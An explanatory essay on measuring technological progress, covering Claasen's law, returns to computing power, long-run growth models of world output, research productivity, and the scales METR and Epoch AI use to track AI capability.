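Under Claasen's law, each doubling of technology adds the same amount, b, to usefulness. If technology doubles every two years or so, as in Moore's law, usefulness grows linearly. Claasen's law has the same form as Rescher's law for knowledge and the same weakness, because the point at which a logarithm doubles depends on the choice of unit. People sometimes illustrate Claasen's law by saying that a computer with 128 megabytes of memory needs 16 gigabytes to become twice as useful, because log₂ 128 is 7 and 2^14 megabytes is 16 gigabytes. If the same memory is measured in kilobytes, the answer is 16 terabytes.

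The Elektor magazine article *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?* uses the same law to explain why people cope so easily with thousandfold improvements in information technology. It compares a horse cart, an early car and a supersonic aeroplane, which cover 30 kilometres in a day, an hour and a minute respectively. The step from car to aeroplane is larger on a logarithmic scale, because it multiplies speed by 60, while the step from cart to car multiplies it by only 24. But the car saves a traveller 23 hours, and the aeroplane saves only another 59 minutes. If usefulness means time saved on a fixed journey, returns diminish even faster than the logarithm implies, and the total saving cannot exceed one day. Returns may diminish much more slowly if usefulness means the number of places within reach.

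In *Classen's law*, Swan (2009) gave the law as his reason for not believing in the singularity. He thought a real singularity would need usefulness to grow exponentially, which would require technology to grow as the exponential of an exponential. Suppose technology has doubled ten times so far and usefulness is the number of doublings. For usefulness to double every decade, technology must double 10 times in the next decade, 20 times in the one after and 40 times in the third. Swan considered this unlikely, given how hard it was to keep Moore's law going. The law is commonly illustrated with the claim that a modern car is hardly more useful than a Ford Model T for getting from A to B. A commenter disputed this because how one travels matters too. Neither could show that the other was wrong without an independent measure of usefulness.

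### What more computing has achieved

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) provide such measures for five fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They gathered records of the computing power used and the performance achieved in each field, then estimated the performance gain from ten times as much computing power.

| Field and measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Time for computing to grow tenfold | Variation explained |
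|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, Elo rating | 242 points | 7 years | 88% |
| Go programs, Elo rating | 246 points | 3.4 years | 49% |
| US three-day temperature forecasts, average error | 0.33 °F less | 5.6 years | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction, score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2.6 years | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells, success rate | 43 percentage points | 4.3 years | 85% |

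In every field, exponential growth in computing went with roughly linear improvement, as Claasen's law predicts, but the evidence is uneven. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019 and the forecast errors from 1972 to 2017. For proteins, only five of about 200 papers gave enough detail to estimate the computing used. The oil result comes from BP alone, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or unreliable. It was also estimated after removing a downward trend of 14 points a year, as the easier wells ran out. At the pace BP actually added computing, the gain was about 10 points a year, too little to offset that trend.

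The regressions may also overstate computing's contribution, because algorithms improved at the same time. For chess, they attribute only 12% of the variation to factors other than computing. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did. They defend the regressions by noting that engineers in these fields run experiments showing that more computing improves results. These experiments support a causal effect but don't establish its exact size.

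A more basic difficulty is that some output measures are themselves logarithmic. In the standard Elo formula, a player rated D points higher than an opponent has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win, so every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Each tenfold increase in computing adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^0.605, or about four. At the pace in the table, a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every 3.6 years. Claasen's law therefore holds for ratings but not for odds, although both describe the same games. The conversion is less reliable for Go, where Thompson and colleagues inferred ratings from ranks and handicaps.

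The other three measures have limits, though they are not logarithms. A forecast error cannot fall below zero, and neither a protein score nor a success rate can exceed 100, so linear improvement must eventually stop however much computing anyone adds. The average error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F in 45 years. Forecasters can also measure progress by the resolution of the grid on which they model the atmosphere. The leading European centre went from cells 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, so its resolution doubled about every eight years. Doubling resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing, so when computing grows exponentially, resolution does too, but at a third of the rate, while the forecast error falls by roughly equal steps.

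Thompson and colleagues present the logarithmic pattern as a departure from economic theory, which usually assumes a power law, in which output is proportional to computing raised to some exponent. But the power laws they also fitted did about as well. They explained less of the variation than the logarithm for chess (80%), more for Go (63%), and almost the same for proteins and weather. The exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11, and over the range of the data a power law with such a small exponent looks much like a logarithm. The difference matters in the long run, because with exponentially growing computing a power law gives exponential, though very slow, improvement. With an exponent of 0.05, output doubles once for every 20 doublings of computing, a million-fold increase. The exponent itself means little for chess and Go, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change it without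 changing any of the predicted results.

### When a steady gain crosses a threshold

Smooth curves can hide abrupt changes in use. ITIF (2013), a technology-policy think tank, argues that extra processing power may add little value at some points and enormous value at others. In oil exploration, for example, geologists map rock by tracking how waves travel through it. Computers were too weak for the full three-dimensional calculation in the late 1970s, but could do it by 1982. According to Thompson and colleagues, about 70% of wells drilled with three-dimensional mapping succeed, compared with 30–35% without it. The method could have become practical without any unusual change in the price of computing at the time.

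Prices can cross a threshold in the same way. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from household solar panels would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, before the cost of storage. Electricity from coal cost about 5 cents. A fall from 6 cents to 4 is a smaller percentage than a fall from 4 to 2, but it makes solar cheaper than coal. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* suggests that forecasters could predict breakthroughs better by watching for similar thresholds, where rapidly improving components make new products affordable.

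Further progress can also become much less valuable after a technology passes a threshold. Chess programs have gained an average of about 38 Elo points a year since 1957. The cost of the computers that ran them peaked in 1996–1997, when Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then fell. Beating the champion had justified the price of a supercomputer, but gaining the next few hundred points did not.

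Thresholds alone do not refute Claasen's law. The computer engineer Gordon Bell observed that a new class of cheaper computers appears about once a decade and creates its own uses and markets. If each class adds about as much usefulness as the last, exponential progress still brings linear gains, though they come in jumps. But the number of users also matters. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. He reasons that the economic benefit of better computing is roughly proportional to that share, so the same percentage improvement was worth about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. Usefulness to society could therefore accelerate even if each user's gains from a faster machine stayed the same.

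Knowing the trend does not always help people predict when a threshold will be crossed. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. Nineteen years later, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

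## Measuring technology by economic output and productivity

Lumen-hours and calculations per second each describe a single technology. To measure technology as a whole, economists combine different goods, such as lamps and computers, by weighting each one by the price buyers pay for it. If a lamp costs as much as twenty loaves of bread, making one more lamp adds as much to output as baking twenty more loaves. Gross world product, or world output, is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, chose it as his measure of recent history because it reflects how far population, technology and capital together enable people to get what they value.

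### What prices leave out

The weights change as technology advances. Suppose people spend $50 on food and $50 on computing, and then computing becomes ten times as plentiful at a tenth of the price while food stays the same. At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $550, or 5.5-fold. At the new prices, it rises from $55 to $100, or 1.8-fold. Statisticians often compromise by taking the geometric mean, which is 3.2-fold here. If computing became 10,000 times as plentiful at one ten-thousandth of the price, output would rise 5,000-fold at the old prices but only double at the new ones. The two measures stay close when relative prices change slowly and diverge when one sector advances much faster than the others.

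Price indexes miss most of what people gain when a new kind of good appears, a problem Nordhaus avoided by following the price of light. DeLong (1998), who compiled the first output series to go back a million years, made a rough correction by adding an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, leaves this correction out because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and he could not say by how much. In Roodman's figures, output doubled about every 35 years on average between 1800 and 2000, which DeLong's correction would shorten to every 26 years.

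Output also grows when there are more people. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, Roodman's estimate of world output rises about 460-fold, but population accounts for a factor of 260 and output per head for only 1.8. Since 1820, output has risen 99-fold, with population contributing a factor of 7 and output per head a factor of 14. Economists still use the earlier figures as a proxy for technology because they think most people then lived near subsistence. Better farming fed more people instead of making each one richer, so population growth reflected improvements in the techniques people used. That reasoning stopped applying when incomes began to rise faster than population.

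### Reconstructing ancient output

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output per head for AD 1, AD 1000 and selected years from 1500 onwards. Roodman combines these estimates with population figures. For 10,000 BCE and earlier he assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 prices, and he fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. Between 10,000 BCE and AD 1, output in his series grows 49-fold and population grows 42-fold, so the ancient part of the series reflects little more than estimated population.

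Roodman points out that his method probably gets some periods wrong. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the same land, but in his series world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. DeLong instead took the relation between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and applied it to earlier times. This gave a substantial rise in income per head between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall.

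### The doublings of world output

The next table gives the dates of successive doublings in world output, counting back from 2019. The dates are calculated from Roodman's series, assuming steady growth between his estimates.

| Doubling complete by | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1330 BCE | 1,060 |
| 670 BCE | 660 |
| 150 BCE | 520 |
| 1060 | 1,200 |
| 1520 | 460 |
| 1771 | 250 |
| 1871 | 100 |
| 1904 | 33 |
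| 1936 | 32 |
| 1962 | 26 |
| 1977 | 15 |
| 2000 | 23 |
| 2019 | 19 |

Doublings became much faster between the Middle Ages and the 1970s, but not every doubling was faster than the last. The one that ended around 1060 took more than twice as long as the one before it, and none since has been as quick as the one that ended in 1977.

Paul Christiano, who thinks of economic history as a sequence of such doublings, used them to define a gradual AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from minor to overwhelming influence. The takeoff is gradual if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BCE and a probable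 one between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because the sharpest drop in doubling time in the table, from 100 years to 33, is only a factor of three.

Both exceptions come from the period with the worst data. Christiano's definition also depends on how statisticians weight prices. In the example of food and computing, output measured at the new prices at most doubles, however cheap computing becomes. AI could transform everything it can produce without doubling output in a year, if people then spend most of their money on things it cannot make cheaper.

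### Separate eras or one accelerating curve

Hanson reads the long-run record as a few eras of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. In his preferred version of the model, output doubles every 224,000 years in hunting societies, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial societies. Output grew more than a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. The switch from hunting to farming was sharp, because the two competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the switch to industry was slow, and in Hanson's model industry's contribution overtakes farming's only in 2020.

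This model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbolic curve. But it has eight adjustable numbers, many more than a simple hyperbola, so it should fit more closely. Hanson also tested his approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century, when output in his data rose 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise, while a version that simply adds four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise.

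If the next era speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, Hanson's preferred model gives it a doubling time of one to three weeks. Most of his estimates for when it might begin fall between 2067 and 2120, but two, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote. These estimates rest on two or three past transitions, which is very little evidence about how large such transitions usually are.

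The preferred model implies that farming and industry should have contributed equally by 2020, so growth should have been about 5.5% a year, halfway between their two rates. Roodman's series gives 3.6% for 2010–2019. Hanson's data came from DeLong and probably include the correction for new goods, but that adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year. The shift to a six-year doubling time is therefore happening later than the model predicted, if at all.

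Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the record by a single process that feeds on itself. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. Output is A × p^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on a fixed amount of land add less and less. Income per head is then A × p^(α−1). Kremer assumes that population grows until income per head falls back to subsistence, which means that A rises in proportion to p^(1−α). He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that an invention can spread to everyone, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Together these assumptions give

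growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast, which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer compared population with its growth rate over the past million years and found that the growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people. This relation explained 92% of the variation, though growth fell below the trend after about 1970. Kremer attributes the shortfall to rising incomes, because people in rich societies tend to have fewer children.

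Roodman applies a more flexible version of the idea to output. With y for world output and s and B for constants, and leaving aside random shocks and a small term for depreciation, his equation is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is greater than 0, as in the population formula that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. The model also includes random shocks, and output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of its simulated futures. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal prediction.

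### The slowdown since 1960

Since about 1960, world output has grown more slowly than Roodman's model predicts. At 2019's level of output, his fitted equation predicts growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. Growth has also slowed, from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% between 2010 and 2019. More than half of this decline comes from population growth, which fell from 1.9% a year to 1.2%. Growth in output per head fell less, from 3.0% to 2.4%.

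In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. That is a good reason not to treat sixty years as decisive, but earlier slowdowns, such as those caused by the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War, came from disasters that killed people. Fertility now falls as people become richer, which breaks the link from output to population that Kremer's model depends on.

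### Garfinkel's criticism of the early data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds very little evidence that it had accelerated steadily for thousands of years before that. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He thinks a one-off jump in growth fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbolic trend.

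An error in a single population estimate is enough to turn early acceleration into a slowdown. In Kremer's table, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so it doubled every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 in the second. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1, 50% more than in the table, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years. Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's post, agreed that real errors could easily be larger than that.

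Kremer anticipated some of this. He got similar results from three other sets of population estimates, and he argued that the scholars behind his main source expected population to jump after major inventions and then level off, so any bias would count against his theory. The agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roodman notes that scholars who estimate long-run population have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

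Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on ancient growth rates. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more inventions, larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and bone tools, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by luck at 1 in 24. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants, animals and climates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of population.

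Roodman replied in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output, which is the case B = 1. Growth is hyperbolic for any B above 0, so rejecting Kremer's exact rule does not rule out acceleration. Christiano added that a model with three separate exponentials needs more parameters and fits very badly after 1500, where the data are most reliable.

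These replies show that continuous acceleration remains possible, but they cannot make up for missing data. Roodman thinks that growth may well have come in bursts. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output being as high as it actually was in 1820. The disagreement matters less for forecasts than it might seem to. If the Industrial Revolution was a jump to a new kind of growth, another jump might follow, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out. The timing of such jumps is harder to predict than the path of a smooth curve.

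### From output to productivity

To separate technology from population and capital, economists calculate total factor productivity. They usually start from

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, A total factor productivity and a capital's share of income, roughly one third. If output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1.3 points of growth and labour for 0.7. The remaining 1% is productivity growth.

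*Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains that productivity is not observed directly but calculated by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output. The remainder therefore includes any errors in measuring capital and labour, as well as the effects of new goods that output statistics miss. It also need not consist mainly of better ideas about how to organise work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) attribute most American productivity growth to improvements in machines, though they describe their numbers as very preliminary.

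### What counts as one idea

Economists can use productivity statistics to estimate how much progress each researcher produces, but they first have to choose a unit of progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They calculate research productivity by dividing the percentage growth rate by the number of researchers, which they estimate from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

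By this measure, research productivity has fallen steeply. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

Philippon (2022) finds in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. He writes in the conclusion that new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it". The next table shows the difference if productivity starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 a year. The output column assumes that capital grows in step with output and receives a third of income, so output per worker is proportional to productivity raised to the power 1.5.

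| Year | Additive productivity | Its growth rate | Output per worker | Productivity growing by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 4 | 0.5% | 8 | 19.5 |
| 350 | 8 | 0.25% | 22.6 | 1,023 |

The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200. Living standards still rise by a larger amount each year, because better technology also leads to more investment, but their growth rate falls towards zero.

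The newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth* describes how Philippon tested the two models. He fitted an exponential to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and compared its forecast with the actual figures up to 2019. The exponential rose well above the actual figures, while a straight line fitted the whole period closely. The gap between the models grows quickly. If productivity had exactly doubled in the first 36 years, a straight line would put it at three times its original level after another 36, and an exponential at four times.

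A single straight line doesn't fit longer periods. Philippon (2023) finds that the yearly increments became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Joined straight lines can approximate almost any rising curve, including an exponential, so the additive model can't describe centuries of growth without an explanation of these breaks. It may forecast the next few decades well but still fail to predict the next break.

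The choice between the models also changes what counts as stagnation. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues that people should expect at least exponential growth, citing Moore's law and other long-running examples. A falling percentage growth rate falls short of that standard. Under Philippon's additive model, however, productivity growth in the United States has been stable, and *Additive Growth* finds a slowdown only in the euro area, since the late 1990s.

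Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that a statistical comparison favours the additive model even when they initially give it a low probability. They add that professional forecasts match it too. Forecasters' expectations are weaker evidence about how technology grows, since forecasters have seen the same slow decades as everyone else. In another version of the paper, which makes a narrower claim, Jones and colleagues find strong evidence of additive growth in the United States and describe productivity figures from other countries as consistent with it.

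### Whether falling research productivity comes from the unit

If ideas add fixed amounts, research productivity measured as percentage growth divided by the number of researchers will fall even when each researcher contributes as much as before. With a constant number of researchers, it would halve in 50 years in the additive column above. The next table compares the two ways of counting for the cases Bloom and his co-authors studied.

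| Case | Increase in research effort | Research productivity, counting percentages | Research productivity, counting absolute gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall | about 23-fold fall |
| Computer chips since the early 1970s | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | at least 1,000-fold rise |

The measured productivity of chip research depends on whether progress is counted in transistors or in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 18,000-fold between 1971 and 2000, and so did the number added each year. Even if research effort had grown 18-fold by 2000, each researcher was adding about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971. Few people would conclude that chip designers had become a thousand times as inventive. As in Kenny's example of the punched-card machine, the same addition mattered far more in 1971 than in 2000, which is the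 usual argument for counting percentages.

For the economy as a whole, measuring productivity growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages removes only part of the fall. If productivity rises by the same amount each year while research effort grows 23-fold, each researcher adds a twenty-third as much as before. The figures of 41 and 23 are based on different estimates of productivity growth, so the gap between them shows only roughly how much of the fall comes from using percentages.

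Economists often define technology as a multiplier on labour instead of on total output. If capital's share is one third, this multiplier equals total factor productivity to the power 1.5, so when total factor productivity doubles, the multiplier rises 2.8-fold. Exponential growth in one is still exponential in the other, but constant increments in total factor productivity become growing increments in the multiplier. Philippon's result is therefore about one measure of technology, and ideas could be additive on one scale but not the other.

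Research productivity would be constant on some scale, but an odd one. If total factor productivity has tripled since the 1930s in equal yearly steps, that scale would have to count every doubling of it as roughly a 14-fold improvement in technology. Without an independent reason to use such a scale, the fall in aggregate research productivity looks real, although its size depends on the unit.

Ideas may not have become harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* measures ideas by patents and finds that patents per American researcher have risen, while the link between patents and growth has stayed fairly stable. Output unrelated to patenting has declined, which suggests causes other than a shortage of ideas. But patents are a doubtful unit, as they were in Huebner's count. Roodman sees no clear trend over the much longer period in his data, and returns to research seem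 to have been roughly constant.

Growth can accelerate even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Kremer found that, as long as better technology still leads to more people, and more people to more inventions, population p grows at a rate proportional to about p^(2/3) instead of p. This growth is slower than in his original model but still hyperbolic.

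The number of researchers therefore matters at least as much as the unit of an idea. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that in the most plausible models, research has diminishing returns and the population must grow exponentially just to sustain exponential growth. These models can explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. They also predict faster-than-exponential growth if rising output again increases the number of researchers, as it might if AI systems could do the work.

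## Measuring the capability of AI systems

AI systems that can do research would add to the number of researchers, so anyone forecasting growth needs to know how quickly AI is improving. Two popular charts give different impressions of its progress. The nonprofit METR charts the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, and its curve rises more and more steeply. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, which has risen in a nearly straight line. The charts cover many of the same models, and most of the difference comes from the choice of scale.

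### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR tests models on 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, using the method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To measure each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

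The AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. With t for the length of the task, and h and β for two numbers fitted separately to each model, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80% chance of success on tasks of 1.2 hours, 50% on tasks of 12 hours and 20% on tasks of 120 hours. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which in this example is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

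A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system works on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

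METR counts only coherent pieces of work as long tasks. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The human experts come to the work without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

### Doubling times and corrections

METR published its first estimates in March 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised them with more tasks and new testing software. The table gives the doubling times for the 50% horizon.

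| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. The choice of starting year affects the growth rate more than the revision does. With the new doubling times, horizons grow 3.6-fold a year measured from 2019, 6.9-fold from 2023 and 17-fold from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new estimates, puts growth at about tenfold a year for recent models, compared with threefold before 2024.

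The revision still shortened the doubling time measured from 2023 onward by a fifth, although the models had not changed. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR also increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but human experts had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions.

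In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software. The software had penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow, so those of the strongest models crossed 50% success at task lengths that were too long. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then examined how much other choices in the analysis affect the horizons. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive to these choices, because the model was close to the limit of the available tasks.

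| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the lengths of tasks | about 7 hours 40 minutes |

In the second row, oddly, a better record gives a lower horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit such failures only with a shallow curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. The third row depends largely on a few machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. The last figure is the least certain. METR estimates that four-fifths of single expert times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that the adjustment could be anything from zero to 60%.

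METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the strongest models fail few of them, and the upper part of their curves is based on little data. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented an update with a new set of tasks.

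According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and people graded philosophical arguments better than the models did.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two experts would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for experts' failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't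 affect it.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's stronger experts attempted the harder tasks. If, for this reason, recorded times rose only as the 0.8 power of the time a typical expert would need, a recorded doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 105 days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

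Most AI tests are useful for only a few years. Early models score close to zero, later ones get nearly everything right, and neither result distinguishes one model from another. Epoch's index links many such tests, called benchmarks, into one scale. Write C for a model's capability, D for a benchmark's difficulty and α for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula is

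score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch fits C, D and α to the scores of about 200 models on some 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, but two models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through a third that was tested on both.

The table shows the scores the formula gives when α is 1. The last column shows what METR's formula gives for the same success rates, assuming the tasks take an hour and β is also 1.

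| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Odds of a right answer | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 to 1 | 22 minutes |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 hours |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 20 hours |

Equal steps in Epoch's index multiply the odds of success by a constant factor, as equal steps in a chess rating do. METR's formula is nearly the same as Epoch's, but it uses the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. Equal steps in the index therefore also multiply the time horizon by a constant factor. A gain of one point a year appears as a straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's. When METR plots its horizons on a logarithmic axis, the two charts look much alike.

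The index has no doubling time of its own because Epoch chose its zero and the size of its points by convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the present one. A rise from 75 to 150 is not a doubling of capability, just as a rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is not a doubling of temperature. Anthropic uses its own version, whose scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

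### Lewis's argument against all the scales

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has a justified interval scale, on which equal steps would mean equal improvements.

His case against reading horizons literally starts from the raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. Raw scores have risen roughly linearly, with a steeper slope since 2024, and each gain of about 6 percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. That figure follows from the spread of task lengths. There are about 16.7 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so if tasks are spread evenly over them, each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks, and a model whose horizon doubles completes roughly that many more. Steady progress in the number of tasks completed therefore appears as exponential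 growth in the horizon.

Lewis then offers a reason to prefer the steady version, which is that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. He can recall a product from the times tables far faster than a child can calculate it, but he might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question for doctoral students in mathematics. These times differ by orders of magnitude, but few people would conclude that the doctoral students' mathematical ability is orders of magnitude greater.

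Psychologists who study response times often use models in which time depends exponentially on the gap between a task's difficulty and a person's ability. Lewis notes that METR's engineers completed maintenance tasks on METR's code about ten times as fast as outside experts. If human completion times depend exponentially on that gap, steady growth in ability would appear as exponential growth in time horizons.

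Lewis's most striking example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, for which METR estimates horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that step added 426 minutes, more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that its estimate is very uncertain. Measured by the 80% horizon, the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

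Any quantity that grows exponentially allows similar comparisons, though. If it doubles every 131 days, it gains as much in the latest 131 days as in all the time before. People accept this about the number of transistors on a chip because they don't use that number to measure how good a computer is. The example is therefore a reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of capability, but the horizon can still measure task length.

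Equal steps in the logarithm of a time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

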